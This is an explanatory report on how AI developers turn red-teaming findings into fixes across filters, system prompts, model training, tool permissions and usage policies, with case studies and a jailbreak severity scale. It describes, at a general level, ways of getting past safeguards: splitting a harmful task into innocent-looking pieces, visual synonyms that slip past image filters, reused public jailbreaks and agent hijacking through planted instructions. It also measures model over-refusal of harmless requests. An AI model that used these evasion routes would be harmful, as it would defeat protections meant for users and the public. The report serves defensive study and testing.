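# Fixing deployed AI models after adversarial testing: training, keyword blocklists, classifiers and usage policies compared

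## The parts of an AI product where a fix can be placed

Companies that release AI products test them by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model or product fail or cause harm, and record what worked. A finding is one documented failure, with the inputs and outputs that show it. The company can respond to a finding by training the model to behave differently, by adding a filter or a fixed rule around it, or by changing what its policy allows users to do and how it enforces that policy. The options available depend a good deal on how the product works internally.

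An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine what text or image comes out for a given input. The system is the whole product people use, which includes the model, filters, stored instructions, account controls and any tools the model can operate. A model-level fix changes the weights, while a system-level fix changes the software around the model.

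Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that have identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. When Fable's filters flag a cybersecurity request, most versions of the product pass it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, an arrangement called a fallback. As a result, Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, although its weights are those of the strongest cybersecurity model Anthropic had released. A test result therefore applies to a specific combination of model and safeguards, and a tester who reports a failure has to record which combination was tested.

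### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer pastes some code into an AI coding assistant and asks it to find the security holes. Products differ in how many checks they run and in what order, but one with a fairly complete set has seven places where something can stop or alter this request, or detect it later.

The earliest place for a fix is the account. Before any AI runs, the provider can check who is sending the request and whether that person or company still has access. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for businesses that build on OpenAI's models, describes identifiers that stand for individual end users. After suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, OpenAI may block an identifier, and every later request to GPT-5 under it then fails. An organisation with repeated violations can lose access altogether. The provider controls this layer, and a block takes effect on the next request.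 However, the block applies to an identifier rather than a person, so OpenAI asks its business customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

Next, an input filter examines the request. The crudest kind is a blocklist, which triggers a block or some other fixed action when a request contains a listed word, phrase or pattern. A business that rents OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud can add its own blocked terms, which take effect in around five minutes according to Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller, trained model that scores text or images for prohibited content. Classifiers mostly belong to the provider and take much longer to change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks spent rewriting a classifier's rules, producing new training data from them, and retraining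 and checking the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

The programmer's request would probably get through on Fable 5.1. Its filters allow a search for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, and block the same search in a compiled program, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. (The first stage of that filter is not strictly in front of the model at all. It reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes the text.)

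At this point the system prompt is added to the request. It is a set of written instructions that the product's builder places ahead of the user's message to tell the model its role and limits. Changing it only requires editing text, so it is about as quick as releasing any small software update. It is also one of the few layers fully controlled by a business that doesn't have its own model. Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps* divides a product into the model, the safety system, the system prompt with its supporting data, and the user interface. The first two layers are typically part of the platform, while the other two, according to Microsoft, depend on the application's purpose and design. A shop can rewrite its chatbot's prompt in an afternoon, but it cannot retrain the model. However, the new prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it.

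The request then reaches the model. A fix here requires training the weights, which usually only the developer can do, unless the weights have been published. This is normally the slowest place to intervene, because new training can change the model's behaviour on requests unrelated to the finding, and the developer has to test for that. But the gains can be large. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards). GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests, while Astra, a later model with new robustness training, refused 91.5%. Users of the older model did not get this improvement until they switched to Astra.

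An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. This matters especially for images, since an innocent-looking request can still produce a prohibited picture. The monitor in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* checks all the text and images that go into the generator, then checks the finished image before the user gets it. With text, a classifier can check the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Output filters have roughly the same owners as input filters and take about as long to change.

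If the assistant is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools (run code, edit files, send messages), tool permissions apply each time it tries to act, which may be hundreds of times in one request. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual controls, including human approval before code runs, time limits, and sandboxes, which are closed-off environments with little access to networks or files. The product's builder can generally change these in settings, without training the model. Providers can add their own checks. For Astra, OpenAI built a monitor that examines the model's reasoning and actions and stops activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then be able to review the action and continue, but in software connected directly to the model, the task stops. Unlike safeguards earlier in the path, permissions still limit the damage when every other safeguard has failed.

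The last place for a fix is logging and later review. Providers keep records of use and search them for abuse that the live filters missed. The 2026 news article *Behold Mythos!* reported that Anthropic would retain business customers' data for 30 days for Mythos 5, Fable 5 and any later model at least as capable. People read some of what the automated systems flag. They are better at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and users lose some privacy. Review cannot recall an answer that has already gone out, but it can supply evidence for closing an account or new examples for the next filter or training run.

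### What testers bring back

Red teamers may be people, programs or a mixture. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated version in which one language model writes an attack, a second judges the target's response, and the first revises the attack based on that judgement before the cycle repeats. In each case, red teaming produces many transcripts, and it takes some work to identify which of them show a failure.

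The outside firm Trajectory Labs, for example, tested Fable 5.1 for roughly 74 hours, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks, each requiring an attack on a publicly known software flaw. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which the company's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into pieces that were each defensive or educational, and had never shown Fable the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers got a working attack only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

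The number of findings here depends on what the policy counts as a failure, and the first job once a test report arrives is to sort the candidates by that policy. The ten show why choosing a layer is awkward, because a filter that blocked each of those pieces would also block a great deal of ordinary security work.

### Counting failures in both directions

Three measures come up often. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the prohibited result. A false positive is a harmless request or answer that a filter blocks. Over-refusal is when the model itself refuses a harmless request. The counts below are invented for a product with an input filter and a model behind it.

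| What happened | 200 adversarial attempts | 1,000 harmless requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| The filter blocked the request | 120 | 30 |
| The filter passed it and the model refused | 60 | 10 |
| The filter passed it and the model complied | 20 | 960 |

The attack success rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The filter's false positive rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. The model over-refused 10 of the 1,000, or 1% (also about 1% of the 970 that got past the filter). The 40 people who were turned away may not see a difference, but adjusting the filter would help only the 30 it blocked, and the other 10 need a different fix.

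An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted and how success was judged. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 on 200 questions, half of them harmful and half dual use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). The attacker extracted useful information for two questions, or 1%. If it had several tries at each question, the rate per try would be lower. Purpura and colleagues describe several ways to judge success, including keyword matching, trained classifiers, language models and human reviewers. They also note that the usual rate can leave out whether the answer would have been useful to the attacker.

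Any one of these numbers is easy to push to zero. A product that refuses everything, for example, has an attack success rate of zero. Failures on harmful and harmless requests should therefore be reported together, as in Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1. With no system prompt, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. On Anthropic's own website, where the product has a system prompt with safety instructions, the harmless share rose to 99.53% and over-refusal to 0.34%. Failures on harmful requests fell from about 5.3% to 0.5%, with roughly one extra refusal in every 300 benign requests. That looks worthwhile for a change to some text, though Anthropic tested direct requests, not jailbreaks, and ran the tests without its classifiers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports the two together, and says that Astra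 improved on its predecessor in both.

### Sorting the fixes

The Frontier Model Forum divides developers' protective measures into four groups that act on the product and a fifth that helps outsiders, such as governments, defend themselves. The Forum was focusing on severe dangers, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own, but the division also works for a shop's chatbot or an image generator.

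Limiting capability means keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model's weights, for instance by removing documents from the training data or by trying to erase the knowledge afterwards. Shaping behaviour leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model to decline harmful requests. Both are training fixes. The Forum is cautious about limiting capability because much of the knowledge is dual use and a little further training may restore what was erased.

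Detecting and intervening covers the filters, so most of it falls under system-level filters and rules. But the Forum also includes human review, ending a user's session and, in severe cases, going to the police, which are ways of enforcing a policy. Controlling access also spans both groups, since sandboxes and tool permissions are system-level rules, while identity checks and different levels of access for different users belong with policy and its enforcement. The system prompt is a system-level fix because it doesn't change the model's weights.

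A usage policy is the provider's published rules on what users may do with the product. The Forum's scheme lists it under access control, as a guide for deciding who gets which access. No software checks the published page when the programmer presses Enter. The policy may deter people who care about keeping to the terms, and it gives the provider grounds for closing an account, but it doesn't stop anyone who ignores it until another layer enforces it. Developers can train the model on examples that follow the rules, or write the rules into a classifier's constitution, the written rules on allowed and prohibited content from which they generate the classifier's training data. Staff can also apply the policy to accounts after the fact.

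In June 2026, Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the company also built a safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective at frontier AI development. Anthropic said that enforcing the restriction this way "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). The terms alone would have restrained only people willing to obey them. Within days Anthropic changed the safeguard, which now sends such requests to an Opus model.

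## How a test finding becomes a fix

The steps from a transcript in a test report to a change in the product are fairly standard. Staff reproduce the failure, check whether an existing policy covers it, rate its severity, choose the layer where the fix should go, and build the fix. They then turn the finding into an automated test and retest the product. The order varies. For example, an urgent flaw may get a patch before anyone has discussed policy. Many findings go through the last few steps more than once.

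### Reproducing the failure

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists what testers commonly record: the prompt and output (or the whole conversation), the category of the finding, a risk level on a fixed scale, and how the tester arrived at that level. Someone at the company then tries to reproduce the failure.

Reproducing a harmful answer is harder than reproducing an ordinary software bug, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a harmful answer once and a refusal the next ten times. If an attack works one time in ten, testers need 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The randomness also makes a fix hard to confirm. If the team changes something and repeats the same attack ten times, there is about a 35% chance of getting ten refusals even if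 the change did nothing.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a review of Microsoft's own testing, gives two more reasons why harmful answers are harder to deal with than conventional security flaws. Nobody knows quite why a given prompt worked, so nobody can tell which others would. People also disagree about what counts as harm, so grading an answer requires a detailed policy. When Microsoft's testers examined an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, because a single picture of a male boss and a female secretary is very weak evidence of bias.

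The team also needs to know which version of the model the tester used. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing an early model without safeguards can help a company understand the basic risk, but the results may be obsolete once safeguards are added.

### Policy, severity and layer

The company next checks whether the behaviour broke a rule. An existing policy may forbid the behaviour or allow it (testers and companies don't always agree on what is acceptable). If no policy applies, Ahmad and colleagues explain, the company has to decide whether to write one or to change how it wants the model to behave. OpenAI's sources for these decisions include its usage policies and its Model Spec, a written description of how the model itself should act.

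Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. This was a malfunction as well as a fraud risk, since a cloned voice is useful for impersonation. OpenAI wanted the assistant to use only its preset voices, which a program can check by comparing the output with the reference voice. A rule against helping impersonators would have required a judgement in every case.

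Some products enforce certain rules outside the model. OpenAI, for example, enforces some policies through monitoring and action against accounts, so a model that answers a borderline request may be working as intended.

Severity affects how soon a team acts on a finding. Testers often rate it roughly as low, medium or high, and the setting matters as much as the text. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user runs into it by accident than when an attacker works to obtain it. They also point out that a model summarising patient records poses far more risk than the same model helping with fiction. A language model can grade simple cases, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but Microsoft has relied on human experts for content too specialised for a model to assess.

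The choice of layer depends largely on the cause. In one Microsoft test, a video-processing product was running an outdated component, and an attacker could have used a specially made file to reach internal systems. The fix was to update the component and isolate it from the network, with no change to any AI model. In another test, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions were written on an image. The testers attributed this to insufficient safety training, which suggests changing the model's weights, although a filter that reads text in images could presumably have caught some of these requests sooner.

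Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the teams that own the products build the fixes. The written finding therefore has to make sense to people who weren't there when the attack worked.

### Turning the finding into a test

A fix is of little use if it stops one prompt but not a slightly different one. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI expanded its tests of DALL·E 3, its 2023 image generator, after open-ended testing exposed gaps in several areas, including misleading images and self-harm. OpenAI gave some of the testers' prompts to GPT-4, which generated many more like them. In this product, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether the rewriting model had refused each bad prompt or changed it enough to comply with the policy. OpenAI could repeat this test more quickly and cheaply than it could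 run a new round of human testing.

Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes much the same progression, from experts probing by hand to a model generating hundreds or thousands of variations. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) adds that staff should assess the quality of the testers' data before building an evaluation from it.

In software engineering, a regression test checks whether an old failure has come back. In May 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in its *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested. Running this jailbreak as a regression test before release would have revealed the problem, though a company can see a failed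 test and release the model anyway.

Model-generated variations tend to stay close to the seed. OpenAI notes that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. A product can therefore withstand thousands of variations on a known jailbreak and still fail against a new idea. Passing a test also means less if the developer has trained the model on the same prompts, so the team should keep some prompts out of the training data.

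### Breaking and fixing in rounds

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix cycles", in which testing and fixing alternate until the product withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used these cycles to train its Phi-3 language models. One round is rarely enough, partly because a fix may introduce a new risk. The researchers also suggest that attackers and defenders might do better working continuously alongside each other.

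Theoretical and experimental work shows that, for any output a model has some chance of producing, there is a long enough prompt that will elicit it. The practical aim of a fix is therefore to make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker, rather than to make the product unbreakable. A fix can succeed even if the attack still works occasionally, so a retest should record how much effort the testers needed as well as whether they succeeded.

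### DALL·E 3 from early trial to launch

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) covers an old model, but it traces several findings from discovery to retest and gives numbers. OpenAI gave an early version to a small group of trial users and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. About 3,500 images, or just under 2.6%, contained public figures. Some appeared even though the user hadn't named anyone. For example, a request for a famous pop star could produce an image of a real one.

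Red teamers also got pictures of well-known people by hinting at who they were, which a blocklist of names can't catch. OpenAI therefore added fixes at several points. ChatGPT, which passes requests to the image generator, refused some of them. It also rewrote requests, for example by replacing LeBron James's name with "a professional basketball player". A longer blocklist covered specific public figures. A classifier checked the finished image and removed it if it showed a public figure.

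OpenAI retested with two sets of 500 prompts. GPT-4 wrote one set, which asked for public figures directly. The early version had produced them in 2.5% of the images, and the launch version produced none. OpenAI selected the other set from the trial, choosing prompts that asked less explicitly but were likely to produce public figures. The launch version still produced them for about 0.7% of these prompts. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component (which includes the output classifier) refused another 29.0%, and the rest produced images without public figures.

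No failures in 500 is a good result, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The prompts from the trial are more informative because they came from real use. They also support using several layers, since the image component stopped around 44% of what ChatGPT had let through. But nearly 63% of these prompts produced no image, and some of those users had probably asked for something innocent, because the early version sometimes added celebrities unprompted.

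Red teamers also found that the input filters missed what they called visual synonyms, harmless words that produce a prohibited picture, such as "red liquid" in place of "blood". According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers had already used them to get sexual images past the defences of the DALL·E systems.

OpenAI built a classifier to detect sexual imagery in the pictures themselves and improved it in stages. At first, it labelled a training image unsafe if a text filter had judged the image's prompt unsafe. But some of those images were harmless, so the classifier was learning from wrong labels. OpenAI then relabelled the images with a Microsoft image-scoring service, after checking 1,024 of them by hand to decide which score should count as sexual.

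The classifier still missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To teach it to find them, OpenAI took harmless images and replaced a fifth of each one with a sexual image. It also made copies with a harmless image in the same place, because otherwise the classifier could have learned to detect pasting. For the last improvement, made when the classifier was already in use, OpenAI had it score three overlapping parts of each image instead of only the centre, and took the highest score.

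The true positive rate below is the share of sexual images that the classifier caught. Each row adds to the one above.

| Version of the classifier | General test set: true positives | General test set: false positives | Trial images: true positives | 64 hard images: true positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels taken mainly from prompts | 88.9% | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| Training settings tuned | 87.6% | 16.9% | 83.0% | 10.9% |
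| Labels cleaned with the scoring service | 87.4% | 9.6% | 89.8% | 37.5% |
| More cleaned data | 88.2% | 10.6% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Pasted images added | 88.1% | 10.4% | 92.5% | 64.1% |
| Three parts of each image scored | 88.1% | 10.4% | 93.9% | 78.1% |

The work cut false positives by more than half, and the classifier caught 50 of the 64 hard images, up from 1. Cleaning the labels produced the largest single gain on both measures. The true positive rate on the general test set did not improve, and the classifier still flagged about one in ten harmless images there. The hard set is small, and many of its images have the kind of small offensive area that the pasted images imitate, so the later gains may not carry over to other ways of evading the classifier.

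In testing, innocent prompts, such as one for someone having a picnic in a park, also occasionally produced suggestive pictures, especially of women. Blocking was a poor response because the user had done nothing wrong. Instead, when the classifier flagged an image, OpenAI's system sent the prompt back to the generator with a setting that steered the new image away from whatever had triggered the flag. On prompts designed to provoke the problem, the launch version produced suggestive pictures 0.7% of the time.

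OpenAI didn't always choose the most effective fix. The people in trial users' images tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI compared several ways of making ChatGPT's rewritten prompts more varied. On its internal scale, changing ChatGPT's instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second model to do another rewrite raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with only the changed instructions, because the second model would have made the product slower and more complex.

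That fix also created a new problem, because early versions sometimes added people to scenes that didn't call for them, including a Filipino man and a white woman in a kingdom of potatoes. Similarly, training data filters meant to remove sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so OpenAI had to loosen the broad filters and use narrower ones for the worst material.

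### Government testers and OpenAI in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested OpenAI's products in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what they found and, in general terms, how the company responded.

In May, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which acts on websites for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. The two teams met roughly every week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again.

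The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. For instance, OpenAI improved its monitoring system by testing it against universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. Other reports concerned faulty configurations that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. More classifier training would probably have done little to fix these, because the content bypassed the checks.

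UK AISI had help that a real attacker wouldn't have. It could read OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse and the monitoring models' reasoning, and test some safeguards with others switched off. OpenAI had also disabled its account bans. These conditions make testing much more efficient, but they complicate the severity rating because some of the failures would have been far harder to find without them.

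OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak then took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which in normal use would probably get the attacker banned. The fix therefore succeeded in roughly Bullwinkel and colleagues' sense, because it made the attack harder, though still possible.

CAISI's work in July was closer to conventional computer security. It found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites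 where the user had logged in.

OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. The repair isn't described, but the speed is plausible, because an attack that needs several flaws fails once any one of them is fixed, and ordinary software flaws can be fixed without retraining a model. Anthropic's revision of Fable 5's biology classifier took several weeks. CAISI first thought two of the flaws were harmless, then found that they were serious in combination, so rating findings one at a time can miss serious problems.

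### A severity scale for jailbreaks

AI companies and outside testers often disagree about how serious a finding is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, FAR.AI's leader, Gleave, complains that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for fixes and make no promise to act. FAR.AI does this testing for a living, so it has a stake in the dispute but also more experience with it than most.

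In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic did not immediately fix a reported jailbreak, as CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts. When the model returned in July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, intended to give companies and governments a common way to describe such findings. Quartz (2026) named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners working on it. The model for the scale was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

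Of the scale's four axes, capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, and the other two describe how quickly it could become a real problem.

| Axis | What it measures | How the scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
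| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | The score rises as the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | A public technique gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work can score 0 |

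Adding the four scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however public or easy the jailbreak is. The ten Trajectory Labs transcripts in which Fable 5.1 helped with pieces of a task would probably rate low, since Fable alone didn't produce a working attack in any of them.

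Reviewers can raise the computed level but can't lower it. They might raise it because a single output, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough by itself, or because no fix is likely soon. Another reason is that the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other unfixed findings, as happened with CAISI's two vulnerabilities. The rule makes it harder for a company to get a rating lowered afterwards. It only partly answers Gleave's complaint, because a company that scores its own findings can still score them too leniently on each axis.

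Adding the scores also means that a jailbreak that offers a small gain but is broad, easy and public can score as high as a secret, laborious one that offers experts a very large gain. That may be right for deciding what to fix this week, but it is less clear that the total is a good measure of how much harm could follow. The ability to raise a level by hand will therefore probably matter a good deal.

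Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of logging software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been severe. If a jailbroken model did essentially the same thing today, the capability gain and the level would both be zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

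The bug-bounty platform 0din describes another scale inspired by CVSS in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It ranks jailbreak methods across models, topics and scenarios. On November 10, 2026, Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system. It grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

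### Measuring severity against other tools

The Log4Shell example rests on the assumption that a jailbreak is only as serious as the advantage it adds for attackers. A good argument for this is that if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in one product barely slows them down, while defenders who use that product lose something useful. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which are meant to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find.

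Someone has to set the baseline of what attackers can already get, and that baseline changes quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. According to a Forum report on cyber risk, a capability that looks advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice.

The cyber capabilities of openly available models rose considerably in September 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI whose weights anyone can download. They found that it was strong at building complete cyberattacks without human help, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers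 work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, but they also cite CAISI's assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build such sophisticated attacks by itself.

On the draft scale, a jailbreak that unlocked this ability in another product would have scored very high on capability gain in the spring. By October the same jailbreak might have scored much lower, depending on how close GLM-5.3 comes to that product, even though nobody had fixed anything and attackers were better equipped. Because the score can fall while the danger grows, a lower score doesn't by itself show progress.

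Companies could also use a rival's weak safeguards to justify not fixing their own. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. If a jailbroken rival counts as an existing tool, a jailbreak of either weaker model adds little, because an attacker could use the other one. Each company could then rate its own finding as minor and leave it unfixed. Anthropic's draft includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline, and it would help to specify whether this means rival models with their safeguards intact or after a jailbreak.

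I would keep the comparison with other tools, because without it companies would spend effort blocking tasks that any scanner can do. But reviewers should date each score and list the tools they compared.

 

The comparison also makes sense only for harms that spread through knowledge or skill. A fake picture of a real person harms that person whether or not another image generator could have made it. A hijacked agent puts its user at risk even if other agents share the flaw, so findings like CAISI's should be rated by what the attacker could do to that user.

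## Fixes made by training the model

When a failure comes from the model itself, the developer can train its weights again. Training has two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a large amount of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it acquires most of its knowledge this way. During post-training, the developer shapes how the model uses that knowledge, for example by teaching it to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones.

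Most training works by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the developer wants. A program calculates the loss on a batch of examples, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times. The methods differ mainly in which examples they use and how they score the output.

A developer can use pretraining to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, or post-training to change how the model responds. Fixes for individual findings nearly always use post-training, because repeating pretraining means rebuilding the model from scratch.

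### Keeping knowledge out of the model

In data filtering, the developer removes text on a dangerous subject from the training data, then trains the model as usual on what is left. If this works, the model contains little information about the subject, so it can reveal little of it even when somebody gets past its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from all the available text, and the others learned from text with weapons-related biology filtered out. Roughly 92% of the documents passed a keyword search. The strict filter dropped all the rest, while a milder version used a small classifier to review some of them and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did poorly on a test of related but harmless biology,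 but the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

Dropping a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes a lot of good text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology and other subjects. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input but didn't count toward the loss. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

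With the placeholders, the largest model (1.8 billion weights) had about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation. With filtering by document, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. But few companies would want a chatbot that knows no medicine, or one that is missing much of biology and computer security. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that a model may work out a dangerous method by combining harmless facts from different fields that a filter would not have removed.

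Developers use unlearning to try to get a similar result from a finished model, starting with a set of texts to forget and a set to retain. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a leading unlearning method, circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the weights so that the model's internal activations on the texts to forget become unrelated to what they were, while its activations on the texts to retain stay the same. The resulting model does badly on the unwanted subject, and the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining.

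Knowledge removed by unlearning often comes back. Rathi and Radford tried to restore missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Their models trained on filtered data were ten times more resistant to this than a model treated with a state-of-the-art unlearning method. As a possible explanation, O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the model's underlying abilities in place.

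### Training the model to respond differently

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts and writes the answer the model should give to each. Training reduces a loss that is high when the model assigns that answer a low probability, so the model learns to imitate the examples. To fix a problem found in testing, the developer might add refusals for the tester's prompt and many variations on it. The training data also needs helpful answers to similar but harmless prompts, or the model may learn to refuse anything on the subject.

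Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people to choose between answers, which they are often better at than writing a perfect one. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, people pick the better ones, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Its prediction serves as a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

An AI model can also replace the human judges and compare the answers with written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. This costs less, and the developer can revise the principles without collecting new human judgements. Either way, the model being trained learns whatever earns the reward, so it will refuse too much if the judges favour every refusal on a sensitive subject.

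With all of these methods, the model may see only examples and have to infer the rule behind them. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches the rule explicitly. The developer first gives a request and the relevant policy text to a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model uses the policy in its reasoning, and a grader discards answers that don't comply. The developer then deletes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers. During later reinforcement learning, a grader that can read the policy scores new answers.

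After training, the model should be able to recall the policy and apply it to requests unlike any in the training data. But it still has to recognise a request's purpose, which many jailbreaks disguise.

Refusal training tends to treat a request as either acceptable or unacceptable, which works badly for dual-use subjects. The same question about how a disease spreads could come from a student or from somebody planning harm. With safe completions, OpenAI judges the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, an answer gets a high reward if it is helpful and stays within the policy, and a low one if it gives prohibited detail. The model can then learn to explain the general science and leave out the laboratory instructions.

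OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both harmful and harmless requests, including in severe cases where the danger came from the wider context and the user never asked for anything openly harmful. However, a patient attacker can collect many safe partial answers, much as Trajectory Labs' testers split their tasks into innocent-looking pieces.

### Training against attacks

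Adversarial training puts the attacks themselves into the training data. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{a \in A}\; L\big(f_{\theta}(a(x)),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is a request and *y* is the response the developer wants. An attack *a* rewrites the request or surrounds it with other material, and *A* is the set of attacks used in training. The model *f* has weights *θ*, and *L* is the loss. The inner part of the formula finds the attack in *A* that produces the highest loss on each request. The outer part adjusts the weights to make the average of these losses over all the requests as low as possible.

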